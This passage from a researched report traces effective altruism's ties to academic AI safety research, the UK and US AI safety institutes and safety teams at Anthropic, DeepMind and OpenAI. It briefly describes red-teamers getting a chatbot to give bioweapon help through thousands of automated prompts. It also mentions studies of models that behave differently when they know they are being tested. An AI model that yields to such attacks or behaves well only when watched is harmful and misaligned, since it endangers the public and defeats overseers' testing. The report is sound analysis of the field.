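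Some research could easily belong to both fields. Silva and Oduro, whose main concern is racism against Black people, found 254 papers that focused on race, only three of which described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others showed that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, but described this as a problem of bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that their definitions put most research on bias in the ethics class, so the vocabulary matters more here than the class totals.

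Researchers' own reports support this. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in governance or in the social study of technology. Most of the experts were recruited through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so the gap is probably wider among people who don't attend it. One interviewee said that even there "the safety groups have money and presence". Another suspected that safety researchers were prejudiced against traditional academia.

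A computer scientist who studies attacks on chatbots counts as a safety researcher in all these studies, even if they have never heard of effective altruism, so this divide does not separate effective altruists from everyone else. It shows that when safety entered universities, it joined technical machine learning, where most of the new authors probably came from, rather than merging with ethics.

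### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, and a second confirmed the candidates and coded them in detail. By this count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time. Well over half of the safety papers in the sample date from 2025.

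They also found that 97.1% of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing. That is almost exactly the share expected in a random sample, because those conferences supplied 97.5% of all the papers in the collection. By contrast, a third of the ethics papers appeared at the collection's three specialist ethics venues.

The choice of topics is more informative. Three subfields account for 72% of the safety papers.

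| Subfield | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | how models represent information and reason internally | 761 |
| Red-teaming | attacks on a model that expose its failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | training models to behave as people intend | 398 |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems whose work is hard for people to check | 113 |
| Agent foundations | mathematical theory of how rational agents behave | 37 |
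| Scheming and deception | models that mislead their developers or users | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | tests for abilities that could cause catastrophe | 11 |
| Control | safeguards that work even if a model resists them | 2 |
| Biorisk | help with biological weapons | 1 |
| Ten other subfields | adversarial robustness, safeguards, policy and others | 423 |

The four subfields from scheming to biorisk together contain 28 papers, or 1.3%. Advocates cite these dangers most often when they argue that AI safety matters, and Silva and Oduro present the figure as a mismatch between the field's public case and its research.

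The true amount of such work is certainly higher. Each paper has only one main subfield, so an attack that extracts instructions for a weapon may count as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities would often appear. Their sample would exclude Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, for example, which they cite as a preprint. The table also lists research on dangers separately from research on remedies. Much of the research on oversight and alignment training is meant to prevent loss of control, even if the abstract never mentions it.

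Even so, 28 is a small number. If the sample missed nine such papers for every one it included, the total would be about 280, still far fewer than the papers on interpretability.

### Ordinary machine learning, or a lost question

On one reading of this record, AI safety has become a normal part of machine learning, as its early supporters intended. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016, now has its own literature. Open Philanthropy funded CHAI partly to bring the subject into the mainstream. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that mainstream safety research continues a long engineering tradition of testing aircraft and nuclear plants for reliability and formally verifying software. They think a broader definition of AI safety would attract researchers and funding driven away by talk of extinction.

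The best argument for this reading is that the same research can serve both purposes. Plaut studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. According to CHAI, he wants methods that could scale to very advanced AI but can also be tested and used on today's systems. If he succeeds, it will matter little whether the researchers who improve his methods have ever thought about superintelligence. Work that effective altruists helped to start would then no longer depend on them.

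The other reading is that universities adopted the name "AI safety" without continuing to work on the original problem, which was how to keep control of systems more capable than people. Academic careers reward results that reviewers can check quickly, and 94% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rely on automated metrics. An interviewee told Bo and colleagues about a fellow researcher who did large studies with human subjects and wanted to go back to computational benchmarks, which give a good result within months. Nobody can yet benchmark a superintelligence, so the hardest part of the problem is also the hardest to publish on. On this view, researchers could publish a thousand papers a year on jailbreaking chatbots without learning how to control a system that can detect that it is being tested.

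Agent foundations, the most theoretical subfield, produced six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% as the total rose from 34 to 1,282. The theorists did not leave, but hardly anybody joined them. Academic safety research has grown up around the original question without absorbing it or driving it out, so neither reading fits well.

If so, this much larger field still appears to have gaps. Two conference papers on control in six years, or even twenty papers, would be very few for a subject that many safety researchers consider urgent. These counts don't show whether effective altruists are filling such gaps. They also don't show that the gaps are real, since companies and government institutes may do the same work and publish it elsewhere, or not at all.

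Publication records can't answer these questions, because they show topics and collaborators but not motives or funders. Roytburg and Miller, like Silva and Oduro, classified papers by title and abstract, where authors rarely explain who funded them or why they chose the subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had the full text of nearly all their papers, but also left out private funding and the social differences between the communities, and suggested that such factors may be the main cause of open hostility between safety and ethics. An interpretability paper by a longtermist on an EA-linked grant and one by a doctoral student who simply likes neural networks would get the same code in all of these datasets.

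## Staffing and origins of government AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. These institutes do some research, such as work on control, that hardly appears at academic conferences. The largest, Britain's AI Security Institute, now has about 200 staff. Several of its first advisers and partners had ties to effective altruism, but its directors have come from the civil service, the intelligence agencies and politics.

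### The British taskforce of 2023

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Its initial job was to help Britain build and use such systems as well as make them safe. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the present institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. He recalled that the pace had surprised even them.

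By September, safety had become the main purpose. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took that name in its first progress report, which set out a plan to build a research team inside government that could evaluate the most advanced systems. The Taskforce warned that AI able to write software as well as people could make cyberattacks worse, and that AI able to model biology could worsen biological threats. It wanted a neutral third party to run the tests so that companies would not be assessing their own systems. An official who had never heard of longtermism could accept all of this, because the dangers were near, the victims would be people already alive, and governments test medicines for much the same reason.

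The founders came from technology investment, government and OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early, became chair and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work to set up the institute and organise the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The government biography *Nate Burnikell* describes a civil servant who had worked on Covid-19 and on housing Ukrainian refugees before he became the taskforce's head of safety. Jade Leung, who had led a governance team at OpenAI, also played a leading part.

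techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* names the members of the first advisory board. Three of the seven held national security posts, among them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A fourth was a doctor who had chaired a medical royal college, and a fifth, Matt Clifford, was Sunak's representative for the summit. The other two were Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* who had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

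Christiano had the clearest EA ties of the seven. Bengio's tie was a 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy to his laboratory. The taskforce presented both men as scientists. Its biographies, which a LessWrong user reposted in *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, called Bengio a pioneer of deep learning and Christiano a leading alignment researcher.

The first recruits included Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning, and David Krueger, who had run the safety meetups in Montreal and worked with 80,000 Hours. According to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, the first partner organisations included ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's centre that tested models, and the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had funded both. Another partner was Advai, a British company that tests AI systems commercially. By the time Hogarth published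 the second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, that autumn, there were 11 partners and the research team had tripled.

A shortage of experts largely explains why people with EA ties were there. McAleese counted about 400 people in the whole field in 2022. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, Hogarth's hardest task was persuading leading AI researchers to work for the government, because companies offered them far more money and prestige. A minister who wanted people with years of experience in AI's extreme risks had to look in a small community where EA ties were common, so hiring people with those ties required no campaign of influence. But the shortage is also evidence that EA contributed something, because EA funders had been paying some of these people to work on these risks before any government wanted them.

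The clearest case is ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023 to see whether it could act on its own in dangerous ways. The taskforce adopted a similar approach on a much larger scale. The AI Safety Institute, as the taskforce became in November, reported after about eight months in operation that it had started testing models before their release. Governments would surely have started some form of testing anyway, since they already require it for drugs and aircraft. But they might have taken longer to work out what to test for without an organisation that had already tried it. This probably saved time, though it is hard to believe that it saved more than a year or two, given how quickly public concern grew after ChatGPT.

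### Leaders and technical staff

The institute's best-known leaders and researchers came from at least six backgrounds.

| Background | People |
|---|---|
| Civil service | Oliver Ilott, founding director; Nate Burnikell, chief strategy officer from August 2026 |
| Intelligence | Adam Beaumont, interim director from 2025 to 2026 |
| Politics | Henry de Zoete, director from August 2026 |
| AI companies | Jade Leung, chief technology officer until September 2026; Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist |
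| Universities | Chris Summerfield, research director; Yarin Gal and David Krueger, early recruits |
| Investment | Ian Hogarth, chair |

The categories overlap. The AI Security Institute notes that Irving and Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Krueger has a documented EA tie through 80,000 Hours. Leung is harder to place because she worked at GovAI before OpenAI, and GovAI's own EA status is debatable. The others' career histories don't show whether they have EA ties, since a former GCHQ officer or OpenAI researcher could be an effective altruist or could dislike the movement.

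The directors' careers show who the government trusts to run the UK institute. Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Ilott in 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the choice cemented a focus on national security. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). His successor, de Zoete, was an adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). He and Burnikell now act as joint directors, and both signed a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

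Leung, the leader with the longest record in AI governance, gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons. She is now the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government broke up the institute's parent department in July and moved the institute closer to the prime minister by placing it under the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across Whitehall (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

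The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees, but a Civil Service job advertisement from about the same time, *Director AISI*, gives approximately 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers a year after it started, so that group has more than tripled. McAleese's field-wide count had 75 people at the institute in September 2025, which looks low even allowing for hiring since then.

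Recruitment depends on people who will accept much less money than they could earn elsewhere. Salaries below the most senior posts go up to £145,000, and The New York Times reports that many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The pay gap favours applicants who care about the work more than the pay. These include effective altruists, whose movement urges people to choose careers by their effect on others. But the gap would also favour people motivated by patriotism or curiosity.

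The institute also hires some staff without the open competition that British civil service jobs usually require. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can allow such exceptions. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. In a pilot that began in 2024, the commission let the institute appoint small numbers of people to certain kinds of job this way, provided that each went through several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission was satisfied with the pilot and expanded it. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the April 2025 appointments of a head of testing, for 24 months, and a head of alignment.

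Hiring of this kind could favour people who already know someone inside, and people in AI safety often know each other through EA groups and fellowships. The commission's safeguards work against that, as do the technical interviews, which candidates must pass even if a friend recommended them. The commission publishes the names of senior appointees but not how they heard about the job. Nobody appears to have published a survey of EA ties among the institute's 200 staff, so any percentage would be a guess.

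### Budget, a new name and the research programme

The British government has given the institute more money than private donors could easily match. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for it in June 2025, and The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million in May 2026. In October the government promised another £120 million, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If the £360 million doesn't already include this new money, the total is now about £480 million. The institute therefore doesn't need EA money, though some of its staff may once have had EA grants.

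In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They announced a new criminal misuse team and closer work with the national security agencies, and said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth maintained that its focus "from the start has been on security", while the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was disappointed (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

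When the institute put "security" in its name, its language moved away from effective altruism and towards the security services. It also dropped bias from its list of risks, which brought the list closer to the one that effective altruists had always put first. The institute still works on loss of control. Its 2026 job advertisement lists alignment and control in the research agenda, next to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the resilience of society. Some of the apparent gap in research on control therefore comes from looking only at conference papers.

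Much of the institute's daily work is adversarial testing. In May 2026 a reporter from The New York Times watched four specialists try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. It refused their direct requests but complied after a program sent it thousands of prompts. The team also broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Staff share such weaknesses with the companies, which try to fix them and report back. In another test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in far less than the 20 hours a skilled human needs.

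Other research is closer to political science. In 2025 the institute published a study that found chatbots can swing people's political opinions, The New York Times reports. That finding would matter to an election regulator regardless of its views on existential risk. The institute also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. That question comes more directly from the older worries about AI, because a model that behaves well only when observed would make most of the tests unreliable.

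The British institute's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company withheld from the public. The institute's researchers also get no information on how companies train their leading models, and the institute keeps much of its work private.

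Judging by its leadership and budget, the institute would carry on if every EA organisation closed, though it might lose some good recruits. Effective altruists and people in adjacent communities have had more influence on its research agenda, but they now also rely partly on the institute for their own research. AI safety non-profits around the world use its free testing software, Inspect.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

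The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for measurement and technical standards. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign because Christiano was about to get a senior post there.

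The employees feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. They also objected to how he was being appointed. According to one source, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had ordered the appointment and officials had rushed it through without telling staff. That objection would apply to any outsider a politician imposed on a scientific agency, so the anger was not necessarily all about effective altruism.

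The report relied on only two anonymous sources, as Slashdot's later summary, *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, noted. Two people's accounts can't establish how many of their colleagues agreed.

In April, Raimondo went ahead and made Christiano head of AI safety, one of five new members of the leadership team. The others were Adam Russell, Mara Campbell, Rob Reich and Mark Latonero (Phib (2024), in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). She answered the critics only indirectly, saying the institute needed the country's top talent and that all five were "the best in their fields".

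Christiano's record was a good argument for choosing him. The Commerce Department's announcement, reposted on the EA Forum as *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, credited him with pioneering reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. AI companies relied on this method to turn raw language models into usable chatbots. He had also started ARC Evals, a testing project that became the independent organisation METR. Hardly anyone else had done both, so he could easily have been chosen even in a search that ignored effective altruism.

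The objectors still had a reasonable concern. Whoever runs such an institute decides which dangers it measures first, and a person who worries most about human extinction may choose differently from one who worries about discrimination in hiring. NIST's standards are influential because people think the agency is neutral. But everyone qualified for the job had opinions about AI risk, and a recruit straight from an AI company would also have had a financial interest. The dispute shows that an EA tie had become a liability in Washington more than a year before the Trump administration began to use the movement's name as an insult, though it isn't evidence that the tie affected any of the institute's work.

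### The US body since 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute Christiano joined, resigned after President Trump took office. Fortune (2025) reported in February that planned cuts to the federal workforce might shut down the institute, because most of its employees were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. It survived, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That autumn Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would exchange staff and work together on measuring what models can do.

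The leadership has been unstable since. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily took over (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

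It also has much less money than its British counterpart. The New York Times reported a budget of about $10 million for 2026. Britain's £360 million (about $480 million) covers several years, but even spread over five, it would be nearly ten times as much a year.

White House officials now clearly control the American body, and their administration publicly attacks effective altruism. Some employees may have EA ties, but the movement has no visible influence over what the body does. But the body's latest name uses "super intelligence", a term that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book popularized and that AI companies have since adopted for their own plans. Ideas from the early writers on AI risk can spread to people who want nothing to do with effective altruists.

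The American case also weakens the argument that governments have made outside groups unnecessary. A new administration can rename a public institute, replace its leaders and stop it from publishing within two years. The public then has to rely on foreign governments, companies' own reports or independent testers such as METR. If EA-linked donors keep independent testers going through such periods, they are paying for testing that the government was supposed to provide.

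### Fellows and advisers

Two Politico investigations in autumn 2023 made the strongest version of the claim that effective altruists had shaped government policy. Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* argued that people with links to the movement had steered British AI policy towards a focus on extreme risks. Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

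The American fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Such policy fellowships place a specialist in a government office for a year or two while an outside organisation pays the salary, which gives the office expertise it could not otherwise afford. The funder can influence the office without giving any instructions, because it has already chosen the subject the office will get free help with. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, that funders have no say in choosing or placing fellows, and that fellows work for their host offices. The arrangement predates effective altruism, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has been sending scientists to Washington this way since 1973.

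Even if every Horizon fellow acted independently, a large donor had increased the number of people in Washington who knew about AI risk. It is unclear whether that affected the government's safety institute, which belonged to the Commerce Department, because most of the posts Bordelon described were in Congress or in departments such as Defense and Homeland Security. Christiano's appointment is a more direct link, and according to VentureBeat it came from Raimondo herself.

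In Britain, the taskforce's own lists of advisers, recruits and partners confirm Clarke's claim that people with EA ties were involved. The same lists include three senior security officials, and company heads had already warned Sunak in person. Hogarth later said that the focus was on security from the start, which is consistent with the examples of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the taskforce's first report. Because so many people were pressing for action, it is impossible to say what the effective altruists among them changed. They probably had more effect on details, such as which tests to run and whom to hire, than on the decision to act.

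### The European Union, Japan and international work

Governments elsewhere have copied the model, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies. The New York Times gives Canada, France, India and Singapore as examples. Australia opened its centre in 2026, after Leung visited to advise its government.

The European Commission created the European AI Office in early 2024 to apply the AI Act, a law that grew out of the EU's rules on product safety. Unlike the British institute, the office has the power to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. Its first head, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act was mainly about uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, so the office's legal basis owes little to effective altruism.

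Concepts from AI safety came in later, with the rules for the most capable models. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting of a code of practice that companies can follow to meet those rules. The 2025 code names four risks that developers of these models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of these, only loss of control would have looked eccentric in European legislation ten years earlier.

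Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and had earlier worked at IBM. The institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, a scope closer to the broad meaning of AI safety than to the narrow one. Neither Murakami's career nor the guide points to effective altruism as a source, though people at the institute could still have ties to it.

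The institutes also work together through an international network, which they agreed to form in 2024 with the United States as chair. Members met in Vancouver in July 2025, during a large machine-learning conference, and elected Britain's Oliver Ilott to replace Kelly (Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*). The network depends heavily on Britain now that the American body has pulled back.

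The other joint project is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and asked Bengio to lead. Much like the UN's climate panel, it aims to summarise the science without recommending policies. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advised them. A second edition followed in February 2026. Staff at the British institute coordinate the work.

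The first edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Loss of control is listed under malfunctions, with bias and unreliable products, while the societal effects include job losses, privacy and copyright. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and when it might happen. Effective altruists have long wanted governments to take that danger seriously, and it appears here in a scientific assessment that dozens of governments support. The report doesn't rank it above the other risks, as cause prioritisation would. Someone who reads only the government literature would learn that AI might escape human control, but would find little of the reasoning that led effective altruists to work on that risk first.

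## Safety teams at AI companies

Google DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers years before any government did, and Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. By Olson's count, four companies together have more safety staff than the British institute has employees. Of these companies, Anthropic has the closest historical ties to effective altruism. It is also the best documented, because it had to publish details of its ownership, governance and risks before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

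### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism.

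Two of the founders had been discussing EA's central question for much longer. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer, remembers sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. They talked about "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good", probably before the movement had a name.

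Dario Amodei also once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025). He went to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous.

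EA-linked money mattered most to Anthropic at the start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to existential-risk research, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, was another early investor. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, then supplied $500 million of a $580 million round in April 2022. By then, FTX had provided about 70% of all the money Anthropic had raised.

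According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, and FTX's money was about a third of one per cent of that total. By then, FTX's stake had been sold to other investors to repay the exchange's customers. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

### Whether Anthropic is an EA organisation

In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026), one of the movement's harshest critics, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, makes the looser claim that many newly rich employees are effective altruists, are hiding it, or are at least curious about the movement. An employee's denial couldn't count against this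 claim, because it allows for employees who hide their views.

Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and helps write the document that guides the behaviour of Claude, its AI model, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo (2026) quote both women in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* and add that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

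They have reasons to keep their distance from effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's conviction made the EA label embarrassing, and in September 2026 a memo circulated in the White House naming both Amodeis among the people who "built" the EA network. But Daniela Amodei's interview came well before the memo, so she wasn't simply reacting to the administration.

The denials are believable as statements about identity, but much less so if they are meant to cover every tie to effective altruism. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that people regard Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. People close to effective altruism also commonly decline the label. In an interview in TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, the technology journalist Afra described friends who seem very EA to her but don't consider themselves members.

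Hiring has since diluted the original group. The New York Times put Anthropic's staff at about 160 in July 2023, and Pollard gives 5,300 for November 2026. Even if all 160 had been effective altruists and none had left, they would now make up about 3% of the workforce. Nobody has published a count of how many of the other 97% have EA ties. Some surely do, but the movement is too small to have supplied most of the thousands of salespeople, lawyers and engineers the company hired in those three years.

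Control of Anthropic has changed much less than its workforce. Each of the seven founders owns about 1.4% of the shares, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They can also choose in advance who would inherit their voting power, and according to TMTPost the names are secret. Founders still run the main scientific work. Kaplan is chief science officer, and Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, leads interpretability.

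The other centre of power is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic but can elect a majority of its board. Paul Christiano and Zachary Robinson, two of the first five trustees in 2023, had clear EA ties. Robinson now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Christiano left the trust in 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. By August 2026 the trust was down to three members, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

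The share-offering documents commit Anthropic to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That phrase would suit a longtermist, but it doesn't distinguish an EA company from others, because OpenAI has also promised to benefit all of humanity since it began. The promise is also vague. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

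More unusually, Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the organisation share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages on risks of all kinds, out of roughly 300. Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company.

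Anthropic is best described as a company founded and financed by people with EA ties and still controlled by its founders. It stopped being an "EA organisation" some years ago, if that means one that recruits mainly from the movement, depends on the movement's money or chooses its work by comparing causes. Anthropic sells software to other businesses, so it has to choose much of its work by what customers will buy.

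### Google DeepMind

Effective altruists also joined Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as Forlini reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). They went because they believed AI could greatly advance humanity or destroy it, and many wanted to work on safety.

At DeepMind, concern about AI safety came from a founder, Shane Legg, who wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and started the company two years later with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011 he wrote on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board, and a technical safety team formed around 2016. DeepMind's safety work grew more out of Legg's concern and early writing on superintelligence than out of effective altruism, which was just getting started when he finished his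 thesis.

The links to EA are easier to see in the team's later leadership. In August 2024 the team listed its leaders as Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan and Shah came from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Dafoe had founded GovAI. Three of the four had therefore worked at institutions that EA money helped build, though that doesn't show what they think of the movement.

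DeepMind's safety team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. DeepMind has had nothing like OpenAI's public disputes over safety staff, perhaps because Google's advertising business funded it and its researchers had less reason to worry about raising money.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had EA ties almost from the beginning. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. Dario Amodei joined from Google in 2016, and Christiano followed soon afterwards.

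In Amodei's part of OpenAI, safety research was closely connected to the race to build larger models. According to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, which summarises Kevin Roose's reporting from interviews with more than 150 people, Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper in 2017 arguing that machine intelligence was mostly a matter of scale. The paper pushed OpenAI towards large language models. His team also worked on training models with human feedback. Before it began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that the model might reach human-level intelligence. According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), this worry delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

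OpenAI rebuilt its safety staff after the founders of Anthropic left the company at the end of 2020. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control systems far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

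Four months later, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, which ended the most direct influence that people with known EA ties had over the company.

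Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he moved to Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the governance team that spring, told Fortune in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A group that advised on the company's readiness for such systems disbanded in October. Another group, mission alignment, lasted from September 2024 until February 2026.

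In these reorganisations, OpenAI moved people into other teams and kept a separate group, called preparedness, to test for catastrophic risks, so the changes don't show that it stopped doing safety research. But researchers working on dangers from future systems lost leaders senior enough to argue with Altman, and some of them joined a competitor.

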